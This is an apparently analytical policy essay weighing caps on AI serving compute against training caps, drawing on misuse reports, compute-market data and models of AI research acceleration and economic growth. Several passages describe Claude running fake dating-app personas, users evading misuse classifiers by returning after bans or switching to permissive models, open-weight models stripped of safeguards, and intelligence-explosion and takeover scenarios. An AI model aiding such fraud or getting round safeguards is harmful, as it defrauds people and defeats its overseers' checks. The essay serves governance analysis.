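AI companies have published many examples of misuse, though they choose the notable ones and see only what happens on their own services. The best example of volume-limited misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report is more than 20 dating apps run by a company in China. The apps advertised real people, but Claude ran about three-quarters of the profiles. In two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy credits to keep chatting. The company hired real people for video calls, which Claude couldn't make.

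A serving cap would have had trouble stopping even this operation, because fraud can require many messages but little compute. If each message took 1,000 tokens, two weeks of messages took 2.4 billion tokens. A million H100-equivalents could produce that many in two seconds on the earlier assumptions. At $1 per million, the tokens would have cost about 9 cents per person contacted. If the apps made $1 per person before paying for tokens, token prices would have to rise more than tenfold to make the apps unprofitable.

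Influence campaigns often don't gain more influence by producing more text. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but few real readers responded. Anthropic put the campaign at level 2 of the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads. A Russian operation that broadcast through one radio station in the Central African Republic reached level 4. An elaborate effort to promote a fake think tank, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), also appears to have reached relatively few people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) attributes engagement with AI-generated posts mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. Targeted advertising was a key factor in one dating scam.

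The Russian campaign described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) is an even clearer example, because fewer tokens would hardly have weakened it. OpenAI rated the campaign level 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. Yet the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they ran a fake research center in Latin America, and that much of what it published was original work by local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians.

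The amount of AI use is also a poor guide to danger in cyberattacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each from 0 to 100 on the user's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the possible harm. The share at medium risk or higher rose from about 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second, perhaps partly because Anthropic got better at detecting attacks. The highest-risk users were often not the most prolific. They stood out because they used AI to act inside networks they had already broken into, and because they connected the steps of an attack so that the model could carry them out with little help.

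Many of these groups could also carry on without AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which counts more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024, found that attackers repeatedly added AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. If tokens became too expensive, some would return to their earlier methods, and a cap would prevent only the additional harm that AI had made possible.

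### Lawful users and defenders

A general cap would mostly affect people who have done nothing wrong. Nobody knows exactly what share of serving is malicious, but the reported cases are small. The largest attempt to copy Claude's abilities by collecting its answers, which Anthropic attributes to people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, about 0.1 percent of the 2.5 billion daily prompts that OpenAI was handling. The dating apps' messages came to less than 0.01 percent of that total. Undetected misuse could be much larger. But even if 1 percent of all serving were malicious, and a cap that cut serving by 10 percent eliminated all of it, nine-tenths of the use it prevented would still be lawful.

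Some of that lawful use protects people. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT flags more scams than it helps carry out. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test version of its own cloud platform for configuration mistakes, and found and fixed several real ones. Companies also need chips to screen requests for misuse.

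Higher token prices could hurt defenders more than attackers. A security team responsible for 1,000 hospital networks would pay $85,000 in total to use 100 million tokens on each. An attacker who needs access to only one of them can stop after the first success. Defenders also have to work quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Doubling that cost would not discourage a serious attacker, but a cap on serving compute could slow the people who write and test the fixes.

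A regulator could exempt security work from the limits, but would then have to distinguish it from attacks. This is hard because both involve searching for flaws, and an attacker can claim to be a defender. Verifying users' identities would help, but a regulator that could do so reliably could deny access to known attackers without limiting anyone else's compute.

### Models outside a provider's control

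Open-weight models limit what any company can do about misuse, because people can run them on their own chips and remove the safeguards. On October 16, 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the open-weight model best at hacking, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates are broadly consistent, given that AISI's tests predate GLM-5.3 and cover different tasks. An earlier version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

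AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models before attackers get similar models without safeguards. A serving cap would make that time less useful if it left defenders short of compute. A training cap could lengthen the gap by stopping developers from building stronger open-weight models, but it could not recall models people have already downloaded. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a June 2026 warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users.

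OpenAI and Anthropic can't ban anyone from using GLM-5.3, but a cap on chips would make it more expensive to run in a data center. But open-weight models are so cheap that the increase might not matter. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attack simulation costs $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model is less capable, but it may be good enough for a spammer, who would save far more by switching to it than any moderate cap would add.

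Attackers could also avoid the capped data centers. MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. At 30 agents per chip, such a cluster could produce the 10 billion tokens in the spam example in five days. Older chips that run a twentieth as many agents would need a little over three months. States have more options. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build Mali's intelligence service a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran local models on the service's own premises, so the ban had no effect on it.

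### Account checks and misuse classifiers

Account checks and misuse classifiers target particular people and requests, so they burden everyone else less. A misuse classifier is a program, often a small AI model, that screens requests and answers for dangerous content. Unlike a cap on total serving, it can help against misuse that needs to succeed only once. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered a researcher planning experiments on how a dangerous bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on the company's stronger models, so the researcher spent several weeks using two of its weakest, which Anthropic estimated gave mainly clerical help.

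Classifiers have weaknesses too. One platform gave virologists access to Claude from regions that Anthropic doesn't serve. After Anthropic banned its accounts, the operator returned within days and began using more permissive models for requests that Claude would have refused. In two other cases, researchers redesigned toxins with little interference, because the classifiers target known biological weapons and the same work could lead to medicines. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has verified. It already takes a similar approach to hacking. Guru and colleagues describe safeguards that block clearly malicious requests to Anthropic's strongest models, and a verification program that lets professional defenders continue their work.

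For mass fraud, reviewing accounts probably works better than screening individual requests. Each conversation in the dating apps looked like ordinary role-play, and nothing in it revealed that the user thought the other person was real. But an operation large enough to be sensitive to token prices also needs many accounts and ways to pay for them, which gives a company more chances to detect it.

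*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or control how models are run. Fifteen rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses, but none is adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. Users who retrain an open-weight model can remove the controls inside it, though controls on the platform that runs it may remain.

Ansari also discusses proposals to make cloud companies check who is renting their chips. These checks could catch some people who run open-weight models in data centers without reducing the compute available to everyone else. Customers who rent chips for serving are harder to vet than the few who need a huge cluster for training, because there are so many of them and software generates many of their requests. Inspecting what they run would also intrude on their privacy much more than counting chips does.

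## What a serving cap adds to a training cap in slowing AI progress

A training cap is meant to keep AI models from becoming more capable, which checks on accounts and requests don't do. But developers can get more capable AI without a larger training run. They can use more compute on each task, train new models on the output of old ones, or have AI agents do research. All three require running models, so a serving cap might slow them down. The effect depends largely on whether the cap covers the models that a developer runs in-house. A cap only on customers' use could speed up progress, because the developer could give the spare chips to its researchers.

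### More compute for each task

With more compute at inference, a model permitted under a training cap can perform like one the cap would forbid. In a report for the research organization GovAI, Ord estimates that using 10 times as much compute on a task can improve performance as much as scaling up pre-training by a factor of 3 to 10. Under the rule of thumb in Ord's original paper, that factor is 5.

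The table below applies these figures to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft. The last column shows how many tasks one million H100-equivalents could finish in a day if a task normally takes 100,000 tokens. It assumes the chips run at a combined 1.5 billion tokens per second, as in the earlier worked example.

| Compute per task | Equivalent training compute, low estimate | Rule of thumb | High estimate | Tasks per day |
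|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 1.3 billion |
| 10 times normal | 3 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 130 million |
| 100 times normal | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 13 million |
| 10,000 times normal | 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | 10^28 | 130,000 |

Ord's own example gives 10^27 FLOP for the last row. That row is the least certain because many methods stop improving performance before that point, though developers were quickly finding ways to go further. In 2025, Ord thought OpenAI's deep research model might already outperform a model pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP, despite using less training compute.

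AISI's 2026 hacking tests also showed large gains. The length of the tasks that the best models could do reliably grew roughly 4.5-fold for every tenfold increase in tokens. This result can't be compared directly with Ord's figures, which measure performance against pre-training. Hacking also suits inference scaling unusually well.

A cap on total serving would prevent anyone from using 10,000 times the normal compute on every task, but a company or government could still use that much on a few important ones. Ord expects this to be the first way that inference scaling undermines training thresholds. With only one million H100-equivalents, a country could run 130,000 such tasks a day.

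Aguirre's ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s per system would not prevent it either. In this example, a task with 10,000 times the normal compute needs 2 × 10^20 FLOP. A system at the ceiling would finish it in about seven seconds at 30 percent utilization if it could split the work among parallel copies. Because the ceiling limits only speed, a slower system could do the same computation by running longer.

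Ord suggests addressing the problem through training rules instead. A regulator could keep a high threshold for ordinary models and apply a lower one, such as 10^24 FLOP, to models whose post-training prepared them to use a lot of inference. This would complicate the rules, and the regulator would have to decide which kinds of post-training count.

### Model output as training data

A developer can also use inference scaling to build a better model. It has an existing model work on each problem for a long time, keeps the best answers, and trains a new model to produce answers of that quality more quickly. The new model can then work for a long time on harder problems, and the developer can train another model on its best answers.

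DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in this way. Its model estimated from the board position which moves a skilled player might choose and who would win. A search program used the model thousands of times to explore possible moves and replies, and the two together were much stronger than the model alone. After the combined system had played 25,000 games against itself, DeepMind trained the model to predict the moves the search had favored. Each repetition of this process made the model stronger. Ord thinks a similar process might produce explosive growth in the abilities of general-purpose AI.

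A game of Go has a clear winner, and computers can check mathematical proofs and programs. For an essay, a developer can only have models edit the text several times and then judge its originality and accuracy, which is less reliable. Results so far have been mixed. Ord cites reports that OpenAI trained o3 on data from many runs of its earlier model o1. But xAI used about 10^26 FLOP on reinforcement learning for Grok 4, roughly as much as on pre-training, without an obvious jump in performance.

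Generating training data can take far more compute than training on it. Training on a token takes about 6 FLOP per parameter, three times as much as generating one. A model with 100 billion parameters can therefore train on 1.7 trillion tokens before reaching 10^24 FLOP. If the developer generates 30 tokens for each one it keeps, generating the data takes 10^25 FLOP, ten times as much as the training run.

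A cap that counts only the training run leaves out the compute used to generate the training data. But a serving cap might not slow data generation much, since one million H100-equivalents could generate the entire dataset in about nine hours. Counting that compute toward the new model's training limit would be a more direct solution. Aguirre's rules already do something similar for small models trained on a large model's output.

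Some training data also comes from serving customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI company that uses 19 percent of its compute to serve customers. About 2 percent of its compute goes to producing customer output that later helps train models. A serving cap would reduce this data, but the company could replace it by running the same models itself.

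### AI agents that do research

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to assess how much AI is already speeding up the company's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

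The size of the speedup is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and the estimate was 1.4-fold when it included models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. A training cap could stop Anthropic from building better research agents, but the company could still run those it already has.

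Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI too much of the credit. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model developed by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labor includes both people and AI agents. If labor and compute grow at the same rate, compute accounts for 45 percent of the growth in the pace of progress. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls to less than half after accounting for extra compute, which strengthens the case for restricting research compute.

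A company can run many research agents on relatively few chips. On Epoch AI's figures, a tenth of OpenAI's chips could run 1.5 million of them. So a cap on in-house agents would have to be very tight to leave a leading developer short of research agents. Limiting compute for experiments would probably slow research more.

A training-only cap doesn't directly limit most of the compute developers use for research. Calero estimates that final training runs use only about a tenth of it, and the rest goes to experiments, data generation and other work, though this estimate rests mainly on one company in one year. He thinks a training cap would still slow some research, because certain methods work only in large models. Developers couldn't have discovered how to make models reason at length by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

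*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed for a given level of performance about 3.5-fold a year. It also uses a theoretical model to predict that if compute grows half as fast, the length of tasks that AI can do will grow half as fast. This would happen only if algorithms also improved more slowly when compute was scarce. A test on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families supported one part of the model, that task length rises steadily with training compute when both are measured on logarithmic scales.

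If algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year under a training cap, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP three years from now would perform like one trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP today. A cap fixed in FLOP would therefore allow more capable models each year unless the regulator tightened it or limited research too.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that the improvements could create a "software overhang", a stock of better methods that developers have found but can't yet use in large training runs. If the cap ended or a regulator approved a large run, progress could jump suddenly. China or other rivals could also steal the methods before then. Lifland therefore wants governments to slow research as well as training.

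### Chips that accumulate during a pause

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that chips can accumulate in the same way as software. He is criticizing Plan A, the scenario in *AI 2040*. In it, the United States and China pause software progress in about 2030, just before an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would rapidly design better and better successors. But they let compute keep growing, about fivefold a year at first and more slowly later. Compute increases about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

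The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as in 2030, and if it collapsed in 2040, about 600 times. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to start one, and any of them might do so for fear that a rival would go first.

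A training-only cap could create the same danger. If the world's AI compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would increase 36-fold in three years. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would then take about a month. If compute instead only doubled each year, the explosion would take about three months.

A serving cap could slow a later surge in AI progress by giving companies less reason to buy chips. Under a training cap alone, companies could still build data centers to serve customers and later use them for research. This benefit depends on companies owning fewer chips, so it would disappear if they stockpiled chips or used them for research instead. A limit on chip production would slow the accumulation of chips more reliably.

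To guard against a surge, Plan A would put American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's if the other broke the agreement. Davidson doubts that this would work, because detecting a violation might take days, and by then the explosion could be over or the violator could have copied its models elsewhere. The other country might also decide to race rather than retaliate, because retaliation would destroy both sides' data centers and leave that country behind.

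The case against Davidson's argument is that knowledge of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, would accumulate too. An explosion in 2040 might be far faster than one in 2030 but also safer, if researchers had spent the ten years learning how to build trustworthy AI. People and AI systems would also have some control over the speed, so it wouldn't have to go as fast as the chips allowed.

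The 600-fold figure is also hard to take literally. It comes from applying one rule across a 10,000-fold increase in compute, and some experiments take a week however many chips are available. More parallel work also means more duplication, as Trammell argues about research teams. But Davidson's argument doesn't depend on a factor of 600, because even a tenfold speedup would leave governments much less time to notice a problem and respond.

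Davidson agrees that his argument matters less to people who already expect an intelligence explosion to be almost certainly fatal. It matters most if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion. He leans toward stopping the growth of compute first and letting software improve slowly, because governments could add chips later but would find it hard to destroy valuable ones. But he isn't sure this is safer. More compute lets developers use large models that reason in readable language, while better software may produce models whose reasoning people can't read. Software is also easier for secret projects to steal.

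### Moving compute from research to customers

Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project want to slow research by limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities R&D and letting customers and safety researchers use more. A serving cap would instead limit how much compute customers can use.

Each company would record how it uses its chips and classify the work, and an independent auditor would check the records and classifications. Capabilities R&D would include data generation, training, experiments to improve algorithms, and in-house use of models for any of these. Research that improved both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities R&D, so a company couldn't avoid the limit by describing it as safety work.

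The first two columns of the table below show the example Larsen and Dean use to explain their proposal. The last column shows what could happen if a government then limited customer serving to its original share without limiting research.

| Share of the company's compute | Before reallocation | After reallocation | Customer cap, research uncapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | 19% |
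| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean consider a 15 percent cap on capabilities R&D, starting in January 2027. They roughly estimate that it would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use the time to set up a longer-lasting arrangement. They wrote the proposal quickly and aren't very confident in its details.

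The formula Tadepalli uses gives a rough idea of what a one-year delay would require. Cutting research compute from 64 to 15 percent would slow software progress to about 52 percent of its previous pace if labor stayed the same. Research that would have taken 13 months would take 25. The slowdown would be greater if the company also had to run fewer research agents. The same cap would delay progress less if it began when an explosion was only a few months away.

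Reallocation would leave the chips in place, which is what worries Davidson. Customers would pay for data centers that a company could return to research as soon as the cap ended or somebody broke the rules. Raising research's share of compute from 15 back to 64 percent would more than quadruple the company's research compute, even if it had bought no new chips. But reallocation could begin without an agreement to destroy chips or stop making them, and companies would keep the income from their customers.

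### Where a customer cap would send the chips

In the last column of the table, the customer cap frees 32 percent of the company's compute. If all of it went to capabilities R&D, researchers would have 2.7 times as much compute as before. Tadepalli's formula implies that software progress would be about 56 percent faster with the same amount of labor. The AI Futures Project's rule for an intelligence explosion implies that it would be twice as fast.

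The effect would be much smaller for a company that already spends most of its compute on research, because a cap on serving could free less compute for its researchers. In the first column, halving customer serving would free 9.5 percent of the company's compute, raising R&D's share from 64 to 73.5 percent and making software progress about 6 percent faster.

The company might not use all the freed chips this way. It could rent them to other firms, if the cap allowed that, or leave them idle. A government could require it to use them for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models two sources of compute for that research. In the model, taking compute from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capabilities research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better models.

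In Gan's baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the original probability is 25 percent, it falls to 14. The best plan Gan tested that also cut capabilities research did at most one percentage point better. These results are the best evidence that limiting customer serving could reduce danger without slowing progress. But Gan limits how long the regulator may delay any capability, which limits how much a slowdown can achieve. The results also depend on how quickly safety researchers can turn extra compute into useful knowledge.

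Larsen and Dean's example shows how a government could get some of the same benefit without taking compute from customers. The share of compute for R&D outside capabilities rises from 4 to 11 percent, and the share for customers also grows. All the extra compute comes from capabilities research. Gan's approach would make more sense for a government that wanted safer AI but wouldn't accept a long delay.

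### Lost revenue

Over a longer period, a serving cap could slow research by reducing revenue, which attracts the investment that pays for research. Calero notes this effect when discussing taxes on AI use, and considers it a weak and indirect way to control capabilities.

Suppose the company in the last column would normally have increased its compute 3.3-fold a year, but lower revenue holds the increase to twofold. Moving chips from customers to research gives its researchers 2.7 times as much compute at first. Slower growth cancels this advantage after about two years, and from then on they have less compute than they would have had without the cap. But they will have progressed faster during those two years, so the cap takes even longer to cause a net delay.

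For the company that halves its customer serving in the first column, the same fall in growth would cancel the advantage in a little over three months. A customer cap would therefore be more likely to slow companies that depend on revenue but use few of their chips to earn it, and less likely to slow a company with rich owners or investors who care more about future AI than current sales.

A serving cap might not reduce revenue. A company that sold half as many tokens at more than twice the price would earn more. Without a tax like Calero's or an auction of serving permits, the company could have more money and more spare chips for research.

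### In-house use and customer use

A government could also limit research by extending the serving cap to every model that a developer runs in-house. Data generation and research agents would then compete with paying customers for the same compute. But the developer could still move chips to experiments that train small models. Preventing that would require a cap on research compute or on the developer's total compute.

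Separate limits for research and customer serving would also give companies a reason to mislabel their work. A developer under a research cap could report experiments as customer serving. Calero suggests checking a company's figures by subtracting its customer serving from all the compute it owns, and keeping a training cap as a backup because a huge training run is hard to disguise. A cap on customer serving would add another check by limiting how much research a company could hide as serving. But it would make Larsen and Dean's reallocation harder, since most of the compute that leaves research goes to customers.

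Lifland points out that a developer could also have AI do research through an ordinary customer account and bring the results back in-house, or buy the work from a competitor's model. Auditors would then have to know what customers were doing as well as which chips served them.

Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, also consider two rules that would limit which models a company could use for AI research. A lag would allow only models past a certain age, and a freeze would exclude models above a chosen level of capability. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, prefers blocking in-house use of models to moving compute. Lifland and Dean consider research caps about as good or slightly better, but would ideally use both. A cap would slow research immediately, while a lag or freeze would have more effect later.

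If a lag applied only to a developer's in-house use, customers could use a new model for AI research before the developer could. Applying the lag to customers too would close that loophole without limiting the compute available for their other work, but someone would have to identify which customers were doing AI research.

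## What serving limits cost, compared with training-only caps

Whether a serving limit costs more than a training cap depends on how strict each one is. A serving limit prevents some AI work that people would have paid for, while the cost of a training cap comes from losing models that people would have used. A strict training cap starts to cost something as soon as it stops a better model, but a government could set a serving ceiling so high that nobody noticed it for years. Serving limits can seem more expensive at first because they affect everyone who uses AI, not just the few companies that train the largest models.

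### Three kinds of loss

The cost of either limit has three parts. The first is the work AI does now and would have to stop doing. The second is the extra work people would have given existing models as chips became more plentiful. The third is the value of better models that developers never build.

| Rule | Present use lost | Growth in use lost | Better models never built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-only cap | None | Very little for existing models | Yes, nearly the whole cost |
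| Serving cap above present use | None | None at first, then everything above the ceiling | Few, unless investors expect the ceiling to bind soon |
| Serving cap at present use | Some, as new uses outbid old ones | All growth that needs more compute | Some, if lower revenue holds back investment |
| Serving cap below present use | Yes, from the first day | All growth that needs more compute | Probably more than with a higher ceiling |

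The three serving rows assume that developers may train whatever they like. The last column is especially uncertain in these rows, because a cap on customers' use could also free chips for research and bring better models sooner.

The loss of present use is the easiest cost to estimate, because a chip's market rent is roughly what its least eager user will pay. An Nvidia H200, which counts as one H100-equivalent, rented for $6.53 an hour in late November 2026, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the chip rental market (Parekh 2026). At that rate, withdrawing a million of them for a year would eliminate about $57 billion worth of use, or 0.17 percent of American GDP, less the cost of the electricity saved. A deep cut would cost more per chip, because it would end uses worth far more than the rent. The loss would be smaller if the chips went to research instead of standing idle.

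The cost of lost growth is harder to estimate, because efficiency gains let use grow even under a fixed ceiling. Capping serving compute at its present level would give up only the growth that comes from adding computing power. Epoch AI estimates that this growth raises the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size about 3.4-fold a year. Combining this with the threefold efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues found gives about tenfold growth a year, which happens to match the recent growth in the number of tokens that AI companies process.

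### Does a serving limit always cost more?

Leaving aside any harm it prevents, adding a serving limit to a training cap can only raise the economic cost, because it forbids things the training cap allowed. But a serving limit alone might cost less than a training cap alone.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect economic growth, helps explain why. In this model, the compute that developers spend on training determines which tasks AI can do, although inference scaling also widens that range. The compute left for serving determines how many "digital workers" do those tasks. Better models are worth more when more copies can run, so limiting either training or serving reduces the cost of limiting the other.

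The productivity formula that Korinek and colleagues use gives a rough estimate of the losses. In their extreme scenario, AI raises productivity by about 14 percent by 2030. If a training cap kept each use of AI as productive as in mid-2026 and held the tasks AI could affect to 30 percent of the economy, the gain would fall to about 5 percent. If a serving limit halved the use of AI instead, the gain would be about 7 percent, so the training cap would reduce productivity more. With both, the gain would be 2.4 percent. Adding the serving limit to the training cap would therefore lower productivity by only about 2.4 points, compared with 7 points if the serving limit were used alone.

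The ranking reverses in their "substantial" scenario, where each use of AI is no more productive than in mid-2026. A training cap might cost very little, provided people kept finding new tasks for existing models, while halving use would cost about 1.6 percent of productivity. Which policy costs more therefore depends on whether most of AI's future value requires better models, which makes a training cap more costly, or comes from spreading existing ones, which makes a serving limit more costly.

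The cost of a serving limit also depends on how high the ceiling is set. If serving grew 3.4-fold a year, a ceiling at twice present use would bind after seven months, one at ten times present use after just under two years, and one at a hundred times after almost four years. Until the ceiling binds, a strict training cap could cost more.

A ceiling can reduce investment before it binds, though. In Epoch AI's model, investors put enormous sums into chips years before AI earns much, because they expect large returns later. If they knew that a ceiling would bind in 2029, they would probably build less in 2027 and 2028, and might not fund models whose customers the ceiling would exclude. It is hard to say how much less they would build, because Epoch AI warns against reading its results as precise predictions, and with the default settings the model has 20 percent of world output going to AI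 immediately.

### The compute shortage of 2026

No country has yet imposed a national ceiling on serving, but AI companies had to ration it in 2026 because they could not get enough chips. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that in late March, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude were using up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. Anthropic made allowances run out faster at peak hours and stopped some outside tools from drawing on its flat-rate subscriptions. In China, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu had outages, rationed their services and raised prices, according to Caixin Global's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026).

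Companies gave up some of their least profitable work first. OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora, partly to free compute for programming and business tools, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited in The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. Small customers also got worse terms. The cloud company CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20 percent and began asking smaller customers to sign for three years instead of one.

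Reliability suffered too. Over the 90 days to April 8, software developers could reach Claude 98.95 percent of the time, which means almost 23 hours of outages. Established cloud companies usually achieve 99.99 percent, which would mean 13 minutes over the same period. Some businesses switched to other providers. A price index for chips doesn't capture these losses, because the customers had paid for a service that then failed.

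Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing policy, told Scientific American that AI companies at the time preferred usage limits to higher prices, so that everyone could keep using their products. Usage limits spread the shortage widely, but they waste some compute. A programmer who would pay $100 to finish a job has to stop, while someone else uses the same chips for a question worth a few cents. A serving cap would therefore cost more if companies responded with usage limits than if they sold the scarce tokens to the highest bidder, although selling them that way would exclude more poor users.

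Heim also cites reports that about 60 percent of AI companies' compute was going to research and development. The companies were turning customers away at the same time. A serving cap with a reallocation rule like Larsen and Dean's might have left their customers no worse off.

AI use kept growing despite the shortage. OpenAI processed 6 billion tokens a minute for software developers in October 2025 and 15 billion at the end of March. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion in April. The shortage slowed growth somewhat and slightly reduced existing use, so it resembled a limit on growth more than a fixed ceiling. If capacity had stopped growing, programming tools could have expanded only by displacing much more existing use.

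Customers could also switch to cheaper models, such as smaller or open-weight ones. Epoch AI expected that a shortage would raise the price of the largest models and push everyday users toward smaller ones, which improve quickly enough to match the best models of the recent past. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compares 19 models and finds that the cheapest open-weight model of similar ability completes a task for about a fifth of what a closed model costs. If a ceiling forced people to use less compute, many would lose some quality rather than lose access to AI entirely.

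Suppliers responded to the shortage with more chips. In the two months to mid-April, the hourly rent for an Nvidia Blackwell chip rose from $2.75 to $4.08. Rents climbed again in the autumn, then began to fall. SpaceX cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, Parekh reports, and Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus.

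The shortage may not be over. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that Amazon has sold most of the large blocks of cloud capacity it will have in 2027. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for Nvidia's best chips fell by 10 percent in November, in most cases their first monthly fall. But *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, reports Elon Musk's reply that rents for large, well-connected clusters were still rising steeply and that prices were falling mainly for groups of fewer than 5,000 chips. These smaller clusters matter more for serving, which can run on slower connections.

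SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new supply rather than weaker demand. Nvidia and its partners are adding more than 600 megawatts of capacity, SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts, and American export rules have freed about 300 megawatts that foreign customers had been renting. A legal ceiling would prevent this increase in supply. The spring of 2026 is therefore a fair guide to the first few months of a ceiling set at present use, but the same ceiling would cost more after several years, when the gap between demand and supply would be much wider.

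### RAND's comparison of tools and agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the American research organization RAND, comes closest to estimating the cost over decades. It compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI helps people but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI can do any job at least as well as a person, and companies can run as many copies as their chips allow.

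Output in Tool World depends on ordinary capital K, the level of technology A and the number of human workers L:

output = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

In Agent World, N agents join the workforce, and each is as productive as ω people:

output = K^0.35 × (A × (L + ωN))^0.65

If the agents can do as much work as the whole human workforce, output immediately rises by 57 percent. Agents also join human researchers, which improves A. In Tool World, AI can only make each human researcher 1.1 to 1.9 times as productive.

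In the model, the number of agents is proportional to the stock of AI computing equipment, and after a "takeoff" between 2026 and 2030 it can grow faster than the equipment. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different inputs. An agent could be worth 1 to 10 workers, society could invest 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP in compute, and the number of agents per unit of compute could vary a thousandfold. Sytsma labels some inputs, such as the takeoff date, as pure speculation. The number of agents per unit of compute affected the results most, and the rate of investment in compute was also among the most important inputs.

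| | Average annual growth | Median annual growth | Average GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

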